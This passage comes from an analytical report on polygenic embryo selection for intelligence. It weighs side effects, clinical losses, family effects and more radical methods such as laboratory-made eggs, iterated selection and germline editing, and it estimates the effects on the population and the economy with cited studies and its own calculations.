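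Alexander's argument does limit how bad an unknown effect could be. About one person in seven already has a score at least as far above the population average as the best of ten embryos is above its family's average (own calculation). If such scores often caused a serious disease, researchers could find the link in any large database that records the disease. They could more easily miss a small increase in a rare disease, or a disease that appears late in life.

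Herasight's researchers found some support for Alexander's assumption that genetic and ordinary intelligence have the same side effects. If the score affects other traits only by raising intelligence, its association with each trait should be a fixed fraction of the association between tested intelligence and that trait. They found that this was nearly true across the 20 childhood outcomes. But they were again comparing different families, so family background could have produced the same pattern.

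Alexander's argument is weaker as a guide to whether selection is worthwhile. A few extra cases of a severe disorder per thousand children might matter more to some parents than a gain of a few IQ points per child. Parents can partly avoid this trade-off by including the disorder's polygenic score in their index, but this works only for side effects they know about. Alexander is less confident about extreme selection. Ten variants might each raise intelligence but slightly harm heart health, and a person might cope well with one of them but not with all ten.

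### Wrong rankings and healthier embryos

If the ranking is wrong, the child is usually no worse off, because even a worthless score only makes the choice random, as it would have been without the test. The couple lose the money they spent, and a fertile couple will have gone through IVF unnecessarily.

Ishii notes that embryo testing can give wrong results because an embryo's cells are not always genetically identical, a condition called mosaicism. The few cells taken in a biopsy may differ from those that become the child.

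Parents who choose an embryo on IQ alone can lose more by ignoring other traits than by relying on a wrong IQ ranking. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of type 2 diabetes, which about 30 per cent of people develop. Genomic Prediction estimates that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five reduces the risk to 20 per cent. Parents who choose on IQ alone give up this reduction. If the IQ and diabetes scores are unrelated, the embryo with the highest predicted IQ also has a one in five chance of having the highest diabetes risk of the five (own calculation).

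Alexander writes that no selection choice can make a child worse off on average unless the parents are deliberately perverse. That is true of a harmless trait with no genetic link to disease, such as his example of eye colour. The claim is less certain for a trait with harmful genetic correlations, and it excludes the risks a fertile couple add by using IVF.

Overselling embryo selection could persuade fertile couples to start IVF, or infertile couples to have extra egg retrievals and discard usable embryos. Cohn and colleagues quote the example of a disease that affects one person in 200. A company can advertise a 50 per cent reduction in risk, although the child's chance of getting the disease falls only from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent.

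Too much information can also stop parents from choosing any embryo. No embryo is likely to have a low risk of every disease on a list of 10 to 20, and Cohn and colleagues cite reports of a few prospective parents who decided not to transfer any of their embryos. An older woman with few embryos left could lose her chance of having a child this way.

### Expectations and family life

In an American survey that Ishii cites, the most common concern about embryo selection was that parents would have false expectations of their children. Ishii fears that parents who put too much faith in a score will neglect the upbringing and schooling that a child needs to fulfil the prediction, or will control the child so closely that the child comes to resent them. Ishii has no data on how such parents behave, but neglect seems less likely than excessive control, because parents who pay thousands of dollars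 for an IQ estimate probably also care about schooling.

The advantage of a high score doesn't seem to depend on a particular kind of upbringing. Herasight's researchers found that the score predicted American children's test results about equally well whatever their parents' education, family income or level of family conflict. A disadvantaged home may still lower a child's ability. The children were all of European ancestry, and the analysis could have missed a small effect.

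Many selected children will fall short of their parents' hopes. With a gain of 2 IQ points from a realistic IVF cycle, a sibling conceived without selection would have the higher IQ about 45 per cent of the time (own calculation), so parents who expected the selected child to be the more intelligent one would often be wrong. The children might also know which of them had been selected.

Alexander asks how a naturally conceived child would feel if their parents had selected an older brother "for everything great". He also imagines someone who turned out to be unintelligent even though their parents had selected for IQ, and predicts that therapists will one day specialise in such problems. Cohn and colleagues report similar fears in the academic literature, including that children may feel their parents' love depends on their performance. Some parents may spend years wondering whether they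 chose the wrong embryo. In a Belgian study, patients already using IVF to avoid inherited disorders wanted doctors to choose for them, to spare parents difficult decisions.

All of this is opinion and prediction. Of the 54 articles that Cohn and colleagues reviewed, 37 were commentaries, reviews and similar pieces (own count), eight were qualitative studies of people's views and experiences, and nine were quantitative. None could have followed selected children through school, because the oldest child born after any polygenic screening was about four when the reviewers searched for articles in September 2024.

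A selected child may also one day read the test report, which gives its predicted IQ and its estimated risks of disease in later life. Three of the articles that Cohn and colleagues reviewed raise the possibility that the child would have preferred not to know. Parents can keep the report private, but they can't get the child's consent before ordering it.

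## How does it compare with more radical ways of raising intelligence?

An IVF cycle with five embryos to test offers an average gain of about 2 IQ points. Stronger methods could in theory add between 12 and 50, but none of them yet works in people. Treatments for adults, if any worked, would not even need a new generation. (Gains below use Herasight's corrected *r* of 0.448 and are own calculations unless they come with a source.)

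### Hundreds of embryos from laboratory-made eggs

If in vitro gametogenesis (IVG) produced 100 embryos for a couple, the expected gain at current predictive accuracy would be about 12 IQ points. With 1,000 embryos, it would be about 15.

Clinical losses also reduce the gain less when the batch is large. With five untested embryos, a woman under 35 keeps only 2.0 of the theoretical 5.5 points. With 100, she would keep about 10 of the 12, because the second and third embryos in the ranking are nearly as good as the first. This assumes that laboratory-made eggs are as healthy as her own.

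Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Heritable polygenic editing*, citing calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation (15 points for IQ). With the accuracy Herasight claims, they would need about 750. A need for tens of thousands would be consistent with a score that explains around 13 per cent of the variance within families.

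Cost also limits the batch size. At Gwern's 2016 price of $200 to test each embryo, going from 10 embryos to 100 costs $18,000 and adds 4.6 points. Going from 100 to 1,000 costs another $180,000 and adds 3.5 points. Gwern expects the most economical batch to be a few hundred embryos at most.

Nobody has yet made a usable human egg this way, though it works in mice. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. The eggs produced healthy pups, which lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own.

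The Californian company Conception is trying to repeat this in humans. It reports in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it turned blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into both future egg cells and the helper cells that surround them in an ovary. Together these formed "mini-ovaries", in which some cells became primary oocytes, an early stage of the egg. The company still has to grow them to maturity. According to Raj's *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (2026), when a woman asked whether she could stop freezing her eggs, Conception's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, replied that freezing was probably still a good idea. He added that clinical trials were a long way off and that the safety data might not justify the method.

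The hardest step is meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes from 46 to 23. Each chromosome must pair with its matching chromosome, swap segments with it and then separate cleanly. In *Induction of Meiosis from Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Pierson Smela, Adams and colleagues (2024) started meiosis in human stem cells and in 12 days reached the stage where matching chromosomes are fully paired. The cells would still have to complete the division to make an egg.

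A team in Oregon tried a different method and had trouble with this step. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* describes the experiment, published in September 2025. The researchers replaced the nucleus of a donated human egg with that of a skin cell, which is also the first step in cloning. The egg then had 46 chromosomes instead of 23. In mice, fertilisation alone had made such eggs discard half their chromosomes, but the human eggs did so only after the researchers added the chemical roscovitine.

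The eggs made from skin cells discarded about half their chromosomes, but not the correct half. One embryo had all 23 chromosomes from the sperm and 25 from the skin cell, with some of the latter missing and others present twice. MedPath's *OHSU scientists create functional human eggs from skin cells* reports a yield of 82 eggs, of which 9 per cent became blastocysts. According to Science News, none of the embryos had a correct set of chromosomes.

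Paula Amato, one of the researchers, thinks the chromosomes paired at random instead of with their partners. If an egg keeps or expels each chromosome at random, it ends up with exactly one of every pair about once in 8 million attempts. An earlier mouse study from the same laboratory, *Induction of somatic cell haploidy by premature cell division* (Mikhalchenko, Marti Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), suggests a reason. Cells from inbred mice, whose two copies of each chromosome are almost identical, often divided correctly, but cells from hybrids did not. A person's two copies usually come from unrelated parents, so human cells may behave more like those of hybrids.

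According to the review *Human artificial oocytes from patients’ somatic cells*, researchers tried to halve the chromosomes of body cells in the early 2000s, and the mouse experiments produced similar errors. Amato expects at least another decade of work before a clinical trial. Even a perfected technique would do little for embryo selection, because each new egg uses up a donated one. A couple who wanted 100 embryos would need more than 100 donated eggs.

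A third approach is to use the immature eggs women already have, which number several hundred thousand or more at birth. Qubit's *Éretlen petesejtekből születtek egészséges bárányok, ami áttörést hozhat a lombikprogramokban* (2026) reports that a team from Leeds took a few dozen immature follicles from sheep, matured about 60 per cent of the eggs in the laboratory, and fertilised about 30 per cent of those. The team transferred the embryos to 18 ewes, and five lambs have been born since 2024, one of which has had lambs herself. At those rates, a woman would need about 550 follicles to produce 100 fertilised eggs, and a surgeon would have to remove ovarian tissue to get the follicles. Nobody has shown that human eggs matured this way can be fertilised, and ethical approval for attempting human births could take five to ten years.

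The most worrying potential failures of IVG are errors that a DNA test can't detect. A chromosome test would catch embryos like those in Oregon, but not faults in the epigenetic marks, the chemical tags on DNA that control which genes are active. An egg acquires many of these marks as it matures, and some of them indicate whether a gene came from the mother or the father. A child with faulty marks could be ill despite having a normal DNA sequence.

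### Repeating the selection

Iterated embryo selection would use IVG repeatedly to breed from the best embryos in the laboratory, and only the last generation would be transferred to a womb. Each round needs sperm as well as eggs, so laboratory-made sperm matters too. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) covers recent claims about laboratory-made human sperm and the scientific and safety problems that remain.

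Repeating selection over several generations avoids the diminishing returns of a single large batch. Suppose four unrelated couples each supply 100 embryos. Technicians take the best embryo from each couple, cross these four in two pairs, take the best of 100 from each pair, and cross those two to produce a final 100. Each round adds about 12 points, so the best final embryo would have an expected IQ 36 points above the founders' average. The process uses 700 embryos in total. Selecting the best of 700 embryos from one couple would add about 15 points, and a gain of 36 would require more than ten trillion embryos.

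Real gains per round would be smaller. Selection uses up some of the genetic variation it depends on. The score also becomes less accurate, because many of its variants predict intelligence only by sitting near the variants that affect it, and recombination separates some of them in each generation. Plant and animal breeders deal with this by measuring the new generation and updating the score's weights, but an embryo's intelligence can't be measured.

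Gwern imagines perhaps a dozen generations within about a year, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million, with gains of many standard deviations. That leaves about a month for each generation. Human eggs mature slowly when a laboratory copies the natural process, and Conception's researchers, who are trying to do that, think there are "no useful shortcuts".

Every round also risks introducing new errors. Cells grown in culture pick up mutations, many of which DNA sequencing could catch. But epigenetic faults could build up over a dozen rounds before any child is born who would show them.

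The parents would also lose much of their genetic relationship to the child. In the example, each of the eight founders contributes an eighth of the final embryo's DNA on average, as much as a great-grandparent would, so a couple who supplied two of the eight would contribute a quarter between them. They couldn't avoid this by using only their own embryos, because crossing siblings brings together harmful recessive variants. One of them could have a child with an egg or sperm from the finished line, but that child would receive only about half the gain.

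### Choosing chromosomes one at a time

An ordinary embryo receives its chromosomes as a bundle, in which good and bad ones largely cancel out. If a technician could pick the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome, the expected gain would be about 25 IQ points. This calculation leaves out the sex chromosomes and any swapping of segments between copies. Gwern estimates a similar gain, about two standard deviations. An ordinary embryo has about a one in 18 trillion chance of getting all 44 better copies.

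All of the child's DNA would still come from its parents, half from each. The obstacle is that a laboratory has to destroy a sperm to read its DNA. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), an essay by GeneSmith, the pseudonymous co-founder of a gene-editing company, suggests moving chromosomes from several sperm into one egg with microscopic tools. GeneSmith says there has been virtually no research, and guesses that a year and $1 million to $3 million would at least reduce the uncertainty. Moving chromosomes by hand could easily break or lose one. Standard embryo tests would catch a missing chromosome, but not every small break.

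### Editing hundreds of variants

Germline editing would let parents give a child genetic variants that neither of them carries. A tool such as CRISPR finds a chosen stretch of DNA and changes it. Changes made in an embryo, egg or sperm can be inherited by the child's descendants.

*How to Make Superbabies* makes the boldest case for editing embryos. GeneSmith estimates that, with existing data, 500 edits would raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, compared with 12 points for choosing the best of 500 embryos. GeneSmith writes that with IQ results from a million sequenced people, 300 edits could give someone a stronger genetic predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived.

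These estimates depend on knowing which variants to edit. A variant that doesn't affect IQ can still guide embryo selection, because people nearly always inherit it along with one that does. But editing the first variant into an embryo that lacks the second would not change IQ, and could do harm if the first affects some other trait.

Visscher and colleagues write that very few causal variants for common diseases are known with certainty, though they expect this to change within a generation. In their model, if editors wrongly identify two of ten equally strong variants, a continuous trait shifts by a fifth less than predicted. Their calculations cover diseases and risk factors such as cholesterol, where a few variants have large effects. In the model, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent. Intelligence has no such large-effect variants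 to target, so GeneSmith's plan needs hundreds of edits.

Nobody can safely make that many edits. GeneSmith puts the limit for editing an embryo directly at about five, because too many editors kill the cell and the cell's repair machinery works slowly. The record for cumulative edits in stem cells was about ten when the essay appeared. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years.

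Two kinds of error become more likely as the number of edits grows. Editors sometimes change DNA in the wrong place, and these off-target changes are harmful on average. If each of 500 edits had a 1 per cent chance of causing an off-target change, only about one embryo in 150 would have none. Editors can also act after the embryo has begun to divide, so that only some cells carry a change. A biopsy of five cells then can't show what the rest of the embryo contains. GeneSmith suggests injecting proteins that switch the editors off before the first division.

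The essay's larger plan avoids both problems by editing stem cells instead of embryos. A laboratory would make a few edits, grow copies of the cell, sequence them, discard the faulty ones and then make more edits. Producing a whole organism from the final cells is difficult, because ordinary cultured stem cells can no longer form one.

GeneSmith's main hope is super-SOX, a modified protein that the biologist Sergiy Velychko and his colleagues described in December 2023. It makes stem cells that resemble those of a very early embryo. In mice, embryos built from one line of these cells led to live births 90 per cent of the time. The cells can't form a placenta, so a donor embryo has to provide it, and some lost their parental marks in culture. The next step would be to test the method in monkeys, which would cost $4 million. Velychko had not found the money by early 2025.

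If super-SOX fails in primates, a laboratory might turn the edited stem cells into eggs by IVG. It could also edit the stem cells that produce sperm and return them to the testicles. Researchers have transplanted unedited sperm-producing stem cells in monkeys and obtained working sperm, although they first used chemotherapy to clear out the existing stem cells. Either way, only the DNA from one parent would carry the edits, which would halve the gain.

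### The 2018 births and the new companies

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them immune to HIV, and a third gene-edited child followed. He had broken national rules and the requirement for informed consent, and he spent three years in prison. *How to Make Superbabies* describes all three children as healthy six years later. This is weak evidence of safety, because three healthy children are statistically compatible with a risk of serious harm as high as 63 per cent, and six years is too short for late effects to appear.

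Several American companies have since taken up embryo editing, with the stated aim of mainly preventing disease. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. Its work is at a very early stage, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos with inherited disorders and test which gene-editing tools repair the fault. The company says it is focused solely on research.

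Some people in the field want more than that. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports on a meeting of about 100 scientists, founders, investors and parents in Berkeley, where attendees showed open interest in engineering smarter and stronger children. In the United States, a clause in the annual federal budget stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for germline editing, but GeneSmith counts over a dozen countries with no law against it.

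### Cloning and genome synthesis

Cloning copies the genome of an existing person, so nobody has to know which variants affect intelligence. The clone would on average be less exceptional than the donor, whose high IQ is partly due to luck and upbringing. If the donor has an IQ of 160, the clone's expected IQ is 130 at a heritability of 50 per cent and 148 at 80 per cent. The gain of 45 to 60 points that Gwern estimates would therefore be reached only with both a high heritability and an extraordinary donor. The child would be related to at most one of the people raising it. Many cloned animals have had birth defects, so the technique is far too dangerous for people.

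Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, with the preferred variant at every position. It wouldn't be limited to variants that donors carry, and in principle it offers the largest possible gain of any method. In 2016, Gwern estimated that one complete human genome would cost about $1 billion and thought the approach would take decades. Any mistakes about which variants are causal and how they interact would also all affect one child.

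### Treatments for adults

Brain-computer interfaces and gene therapy of the brain would act on people who are already alive, so there would be no need to wait about twenty years for a child to grow up. Adults could also consent for themselves, which Visscher and colleagues count as an advantage over editing embryos.

Gene therapy already works for some single-gene disorders. British and American regulators have approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, in which doctors edit a patient's blood stem cells outside the body. To raise intelligence with gene editing, doctors would have to edit neurons inside the brain. The gene editors would have to reach billions of neurons and make hundreds of changes in each one without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. Different cells would end up with different errors, and nobody could sequence them all to check.

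Even perfect delivery might not help much, because many of the variants may act while the brain is forming, before birth and in childhood. The weights in a polygenic score come from people who had their variants from conception, so they can't predict the effect of changing one at age 40. Visscher and colleagues consider it an open question whether editing in adults will ever work for traits that depend on many genes, particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

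Brain-computer interfaces have a better record in patients, but they serve a different purpose. Implanted electrodes have let paralysed people move a cursor or produce text by attempting to move or speak. This restores a lost connection between the brain and the outside world but doesn't improve reasoning, and a healthy person can already use eyes and fingers to exchange information with a computer. No implant has been shown to raise a healthy adult's IQ. But surgeons can switch off an implant and usually remove it, which makes this the most reversible of the methods.

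### The methods compared

The last column shows how rare the resulting polygenic score would be among people alive today, if the parents or founders have average scores.

| Method | Expected gain (IQ points) | Readiness | Main kind of harm | Reversible? | People with such a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo selection, 5–10 embryos | 5.5–7.3 in theory, 2–4 after clinical losses | On sale | IVF and biopsy | No, but alters no DNA | 1 in 5 to 1 in 7 |
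| IVG, 100–1,000 embryos | 12–15 | Works in mice; immature human eggs only | Chromosome and epigenetic errors | No | 1 in 26 to 1 in 90 |
| Chromosome selection | About 25 | Idea only | Lost or broken chromosomes | No | 1 in 8,000 |
| Iterated selection, three rounds | Up to 36 | Needs complete IVG | Errors that build up each round | No | 1 in 20 million |
| Editing, 500 variants | About 50 (GeneSmith) | About ten edits in stem cells | Off-target changes, wrong targets | No, and descendants can inherit it | Nobody |
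| Cloning, donor with an IQ of 160 | 30–48 | Works in animals, with defects | Birth defects | No | The donor |
| Genome synthesis | No clear limit | Decades away | Errors anywhere in the genome | No, and descendants can inherit it | Possibly nobody |
| Adult gene therapy | Unknown | Not for intelligence | Damage to brain cells | No, but not inherited | Does not apply |
| Brain-computer interface | None shown | In trials for paralysis | Bleeding, infection | Largely | Does not apply |

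The danger of IVG, which is untested, comes from how the laboratory makes the eggs, because the children's scores would be no more unusual than those of millions of living people. Iterated selection and large-scale editing, also untested, add a second danger because they would produce genomes unlike any researchers have studied.

### Does the prediction hold far outside the observed range?

To test the assumption that genetic effects simply add up, researchers have studied people whose scores are mostly within two or three standard deviations of the average. A gain of 50 points corresponds to 7.4 standard deviations of Herasight's score, which would occur naturally about once in 20 trillion births.

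That comparison somewhat exaggerates how unusual the change is, because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on intelligence. If heritability is 50 per cent, 50 points is 4.7 standard deviations of the total genetic influence, and about one person in 800,000 is that far above average. But those people's advantage comes from many thousands of variants across the genome, and none of them has the favoured version at all 500 edited places.

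Visscher and colleagues note that most genetic variation behaves additively, both in human data and in selection experiments on animals. GeneSmith's best evidence is that breeders have made meat chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants in one bird rather than waiting for new mutations. This should have been impossible if effects stopped adding up soon past the natural range.

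Modern meat chickens are unhealthy, however. GeneSmith replies that breeders cared about health only where it affected productivity, and that parents would choose differently. That is a fair point, but breeders also worked over many generations, checking each one and breeding from the birds that did well. The first child with 500 edits would be born without that gradual testing. Body weight is also a simpler target than intelligence, since a chicken can become heavier while many of its organs work less well.

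A small departure from a straight line can hide in present data and become large later. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true effect of a score *s* standard deviations above average is

IQ gain = 6.7*s* − 0.5*s*²

At one standard deviation, the second term subtracts half an IQ point, which researchers could easily miss. At 7.4 standard deviations, it subtracts 27 points and leaves a gain of only about 22. The gain peaks just before 7.4, so further edits would lower IQ. A curve like this would arise if many variants raise intelligence by pushing some feature of the brain towards an ideal value, because enough of them together would push it past that value.

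Variants could also interact harmfully in less regular ways. A reader of *How to Make Superbabies* asked what happens if two variants, each helpful alone, together make a person brilliant at arithmetic but unable to tie their shoes. Visscher and colleagues accept that two rare variants may interact harmfully without anyone having seen it, because so few people carry both. They also modelled stabilising selection, in which people do best near the middle of a trait's range, and found that large changes in such a trait could substantially reduce survival and fertility.

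IQ is poorly defined at very high levels because too few people score that high to calibrate a test. Another reader made this objection in *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies*, calling precise figures such as 5, 7 or 20 standard deviations misleading because they lie beyond the range of any validated test. An estimated gain of 50 points still means something for a child of average parents, since some people do score 150, but if both parents have IQs of 140, the same gain implies an IQ of 190, and nobody can say what that score would measure.

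### What a larger gain costs in safety

Embryo selection is safer than these methods largely because it changes so little. It alters no DNA, and many healthy people already have the same score as the child. Both protections weaken as the gain grows, and known side effects increase.

For autism, for example, Gusev's genetic correlation of 0.21 implied five or six extra cases per 1,000 children for a gain of 11.5 points, given a perfect score and ten embryos. Under the same assumptions, a gain of 50 points would add about 34 cases per 1,000, which is about six times as many for a gain a little over four times as large. GeneSmith answers that editors could choose variants with fewer side effects, or edit against the second trait at the same time. That should work for side effects that someone has measured.

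A cautious middle course would be to stay within the range of living people. GeneSmith recommends something close to this for the first generation, and Visscher and colleagues discuss limiting edits to combinations that occur naturally. If parents accepted only scores that at least one person in 1,000 reaches, the largest gain for a couple with average scores would be about 21 points. A database of half a million people would contain roughly 500 with scores that high, enough to reveal a serious disease if it were common among them but not if it were rare.

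## How much could it raise the intelligence of a population?

With ordinary IVF, embryo selection would barely change a country's average intelligence. About 2.8 per cent of American births follow IVF. If parents selected every one of those children for a gain of 6 IQ points, the mean of that year's birth cohort would rise by about 0.17 points. The number of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 7 per cent. (Figures in this section are own calculations unless they come with a source.)

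### The gain per child times the share of births

The effect on the average is a single multiplication:

rise in the cohort's mean = share of births selected × average gain per selected child

Using the best current polygenic scores to choose among five to ten embryos could in theory raise IQ by about 6 points. After clinical losses, a woman under 35 with five embryos to test can expect a gain of about 2 points, so the table shows both estimates.

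| Share of births selected | Rise in mean, 6-point gain | Rise in mean, 2-point gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8% (all US IVF births) | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Researchers would have to test about 125,000 people from each of two birth cohorts to reliably detect a rise of 0.17 points. Current use is far below even the level in the first row of the table, with hundreds of births at most by the time of NPR's report in May 2026. If 1,000 American children a year each gained 6 points from selection, the mean of a cohort of 3.6 million would rise by 0.002 points.

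### More people at the top

A small shift in the average causes a much larger proportional change in the number of people with extreme scores, because the normal curve falls steeply there. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 741 scores higher. If the mean rose by 6 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 215 would score above 145.

| IQ above | Without selection | Selected for 6 points | Increase in whole cohort, 2.8% selected | 10% selected | 50% selected |
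| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 18 | 4% | 14% | 70% |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 215 | 7% | 25% | 123% |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 6,300 | 11% | 40% | 201% |

About 4,900 of the people born in the United States each year will have an IQ above 145. If embryo selection raised the IQ of all IVF children by 6 points, it would add about 330 people to that group. A more realistic gain of 2 points would add about 70.

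These figures are somewhat too high, because selection would also slightly narrow the spread of IQ scores. Parents who always transfer the top-ranked embryo pass over its lower-scoring siblings, so with six embryos the standard deviation among selected children would be about 14.6 instead of 15. The number of selected children above 145 would then be 2.7 times what it would be without selection, rather than 3.5 times, and the number in the whole cohort would rise by 5 per cent rather than 7 per cent.

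Above-average ability among the parents would have the opposite effect. Suppose the couples who use selection would otherwise have children with an average IQ of 110. The cohort's mean would rise by the same amount as before, since the gain doesn't depend on the parents' ability. But many more of their children would already be close to 145, so a 6-point shift would move about five times as many above 145 as it would for average parents. With 2.8 per cent of births selected and an unchanged spread, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 35 per cent instead of 7. People who buy IQ estimates are probably better educated than average, so the true figure for a given gain is likely to lie between the two.

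Gwern claims that if today's IVF users alone could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would immediately dominate the next generation's elite positions. He assumes gains of one to two standard deviations. With a gain of two (30 points), selected children would make up 77 per cent of people with an IQ above 145, despite being 2.8 per cent of births. With the 12 points that current scores would give with 100 embryos, they would make up 23 per cent, which is far more than their share of births but not dominance. With a gain of 6 points, they would make up 9 per cent.

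### Shulman and Bostrom's adoption scenarios

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gains for different combinations of how many parents use selection and how many embryos they choose from. These estimates assume perfect prediction and no clinical losses.

| Share of births | Best of 2 embryos (4 points) | Best of 10 (12 points) | Best of 100 (19 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.25% | Negligible in one generation; the controversy matters more | Negligible in one generation | Selected people are a noticeable minority in the most selective jobs |
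| 10% | Slight effect | A large fraction of Harvard students; the second generation dominates demanding professions | The first generation already dominates science, law, medicine and engineering |
| Over 90% | Far fewer learning disabilities; high scorers more than double by the second generation | Substantial growth in education and income | IQs typical of eminent scientists become at least ten times as common |

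The middle column is consistent with a normal distribution of IQ. If 10 per cent of children gained 12 points, they would make up 36 per cent of everyone above 130, roughly the group from which the most selective universities recruit. If they gained the 2 points that a real IVF cycle now offers, they would make up 13 per cent of that group, only slightly more than their 10 per cent share of births.

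Current technology therefore belongs in the left-hand column, since even a young woman with five chromosomally normal embryos can expect a gain of only 3.7 points. Uptake is also some way below the first row, where 0.25 per cent of American births would be 9,000 children a year. Shulman and Bostrom's dramatic outcomes need either hundreds of embryos per couple or near-universal use of IVF.

### Build-up over generations

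Children inherit their parents' variants, so the gain from one generation carries over into the next. If parents select the same share of births each time, and selected people have as many children as everyone else,

rise in the mean after *t* generations = *t* × share selected × gain per child

If embryo selection gave each selected child a 6-point gain in IQ, three generations would raise the population average by 0.5 points with selection used in 2.8 per cent of births, 1.8 points at 10 per cent and 9 points at 50 per cent. The third generation would be born about 60 years after the first.

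Without further selection, a family's gain shrinks each generation as its members have children with unselected people. A woman who gained 6 points from selection would pass on 3 points on average to her children and 1.5 to her grandchildren. This does not reduce the gain to the population as a whole, because the same variants are spread among more people. If every generation of a family selected embryos and married into families that did the same, the gain would reach 18 points after three generations.

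In Noema's *Optimized Offspring*, the researcher Perreault describes how "some cultural choices become biologically ratcheted into future generations". He compares embryo selection to the spread of contraception, which also changed who was born, although nobody designed it as an evolutionary intervention.

A lack of genetic variation would not be the main limit for a long time, because each generation reshuffles its parents' chromosomes and choosing among a handful of siblings removes only a little of the resulting variation. The scores would slowly lose accuracy, but researchers could recalculate their weights as each generation grew up and took tests.

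The slow pace matters more, because even if every couple in a country selected for a gain of 6 points, the mean would rise by only about 2 points per decade with 30-year generations. Large effects would require parents to keep using the same method for most of a century, and Gwern is certain that other technologies would supersede it before then. He compares the excitement over embryo selection with early claims that IVF would change what it means to be human. IVF has helped many parents have children without transforming society, and he expects selection to do the same.

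### The Flynn effect, schooling and iodine

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly 3 points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. If embryo selection added 6 points to the score of every American child born through IVF, the average across all American births would rise by as much as about seven months of that trend. The same gain in 10 per cent of births would match two years of the trend, and in half of all births it would match ten years.

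The comparison with the Flynn effect may be slightly unfair to selection. Scores rose fastest on abstract puzzles and much more slowly on vocabulary and arithmetic, so researchers dispute how much of the rise was in general ability. Herasight's score, by contrast, predicts a common factor drawn from several tests. The Flynn effect can also reverse. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found both the rise and the later fall among Norwegian brothers born in different years. Since brothers have the same parents, changes in which families had children can't explain the trend.

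There is good evidence that more schooling raises intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year. Some of these studies used reforms that forced pupils to stay at school longer, which avoids the bias that arises when abler pupils choose to stay. The gain in those studies was about 2 points per year. To raise a cohort's mean by as much as one extra year of school for every pupil, embryo selection would have to add 6 points in a third of all births, or 2 points in every birth.

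Iodised salt shows how much correcting a deficiency can raise a population's intelligence. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain growth before birth, and American producers began adding it to salt in 1924. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared military recruits born before and after that change, in regions with naturally high and low iodine. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, which averages to nearly 4 points across the whole population. Iodising salt costs a few cents per person per year, and to match that average gain, embryo selection that added 6 points per birth would have to be used in more than 60 per cent of births.

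However, a country can correct an iodine deficiency only once, and most rich countries have already done so. They have also moved most teenagers into school. Selection could add to these gains, and could keep doing so after every child is well fed and well taught. But wherever pregnant women still lack iodine, iodized salt is by far the better investment.

### Does higher ability raise output?

*Do better schools lead to more growth?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2012) found that countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher on international tests had economic growth nearly two percentage points higher per year. If this relationship were entirely causal and applied to IQ, a rise of 0.17 points would add about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. A rise of 3 points would add about 0.4 percentage points, enough to make an economy some 20 per cent larger after 50 years. In either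 case, the full effect would begin only once selected cohorts made up the whole workforce.

It is still unclear how much of the association is causal. Growth pays for better schools, and well-run countries may have both good schools and good economic policy. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule out such explanations, for instance by comparing immigrants to the United States who were educated in their home country with immigrants from the same country who went to American schools. Schooling in a high-scoring country was associated with higher earnings in the United States. This is evidence that learned skills are valuable, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a genetic difference between people with the same schooling.

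Comparisons within families come closer to what embryo selection would do. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked Finnish men's conscription tests to patents and found that men with higher IQs were more likely to become inventors, even when comparing brothers close in age. In Herasight's sibling data, described earlier, one standard deviation of genetic score was associated with 0.10 standard deviations of family income. A 2-point IQ gain corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations of that score, so it would raise family income by about 0.03 standard deviations. That is a small change, though a meaningful amount of money over a lifetime.

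Some of that income might come at other people's expense, if a selected child takes a place at law school that someone else would have filled. But people can use a scientific discovery or an invention without taking it away from anyone else, so the upper tail may matter more than the average.

Greater ability seems to help even at the very top. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed people who had scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematics as young teenagers. Among those who later earned the same kind of degree, the higher scorers published more scientific papers and obtained more patents. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) found a similar pattern among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications later. Neither study compared siblings, so motivation, coaching and family background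 could explain part of the difference.

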